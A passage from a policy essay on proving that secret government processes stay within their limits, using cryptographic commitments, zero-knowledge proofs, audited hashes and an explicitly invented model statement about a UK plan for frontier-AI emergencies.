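*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for American surveillance orders. A judge who signs an order posts a cryptographic commitment to it on a public ledger that people can add to but not erase. The police and the technology company post commitments to what they request and hand over. They can then prove that a request was consistent with the order without revealing either. The system is meant to catch abuses like those of a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who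 forged judges' signatures to spy on a love interest. It also lets hundreds of judges calculate national totals together without disclosing their individual cases. The researchers tested the main cryptographic steps and found them fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a government kept to a precise limit in its emergency plan. If the secret plan allowed ministers to close a network for at most 48 hours, and a secret order closed it for 36, the government could prove that the order was within the limit without disclosing either number. It could not use such a proof to show that the closure was proportionate, because proportionality is a matter of judgement and cannot be calculated.

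The main weakness of all these methods is that officials may not record what they do. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot guarantee that a log matches real events. A government could commit to a respectable plan while intending to use a different one. An independent reviewer can partly address this problem by hashing the text that the department provides and confirming that the result matches the published hash. The reviewer's opinion then applies to one exact text, and the people who take part in the next exercise can say whether it was the plan they followed.

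### A model public statement

A government could combine several of these methods in one short statement. The following example is invented, as are the plan and the dates:

> The government has a plan for responding to an emergency involving a frontier AI system, whether people are misusing the system or it is acting on its own. The Minister for AI is responsible for it. The plan relies on Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and on voluntary agreements with companies. It does not rely on any unpublished legal power. Officials last rehearsed it in March 2027 with AI developers, cloud companies and hospitals. They identified 14 lessons and have acted on nine. The National Audit Office has read the whole plan and published its opinion in May 2027.

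Confirming that the plan exists would reveal little about what worries the British government, because ministers have already publicly discussed loss of control and incidents involving AI agents. Mentioning both misuse and loss of control also avoids suggesting that officials have neglected one of them.

The statement names the responsible minister so that MPs know whom to question. A fraudster could use the name to pose as someone from the minister's office, but could do that with any minister, so the benefit to MPs outweighs the risk. The statement leaves out officials' names and telephone numbers.

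**Legal basis.** A careful reader would notice that there is no dedicated shutdown power, but an attacker's lawyer could work that out from the statute book. The government loses nothing by including the sentence about unpublished powers if it is true. If the plan did depend on a secret reading of the law, the minister could not honestly include that sentence, and MPs could ask why it was missing.

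The date of the last exercise shows how recently staff have practised. If that exercise were five years old, an attacker might expect a slow response, but MPs would also have a reason to demand a new one. The government should announce each exercise only afterwards, so that nobody can prepare to eavesdrop on it. Readers can tell from the figures that five weaknesses may remain, but not what they are. Naming the sectors rather than the companies avoids giving an attacker a list of targets.

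A spy who saw the auditors' published opinion would learn that people outside the department had read the plan, and might try to steal their notes. The auditors could reduce this risk by reading the plan in the department's offices and leaving their notes there. An unfavourable opinion would also reveal that the plan was weak, so the auditors could publish their opinion immediately but withhold the detailed reasons for a fixed period, say six months, while officials fixed the plan.

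The government would also need to issue the statement on the same date every year and include the same items. If it dropped the sentence about the National Audit Office after a bad review, readers would probably infer from the omission that the review had gone badly.
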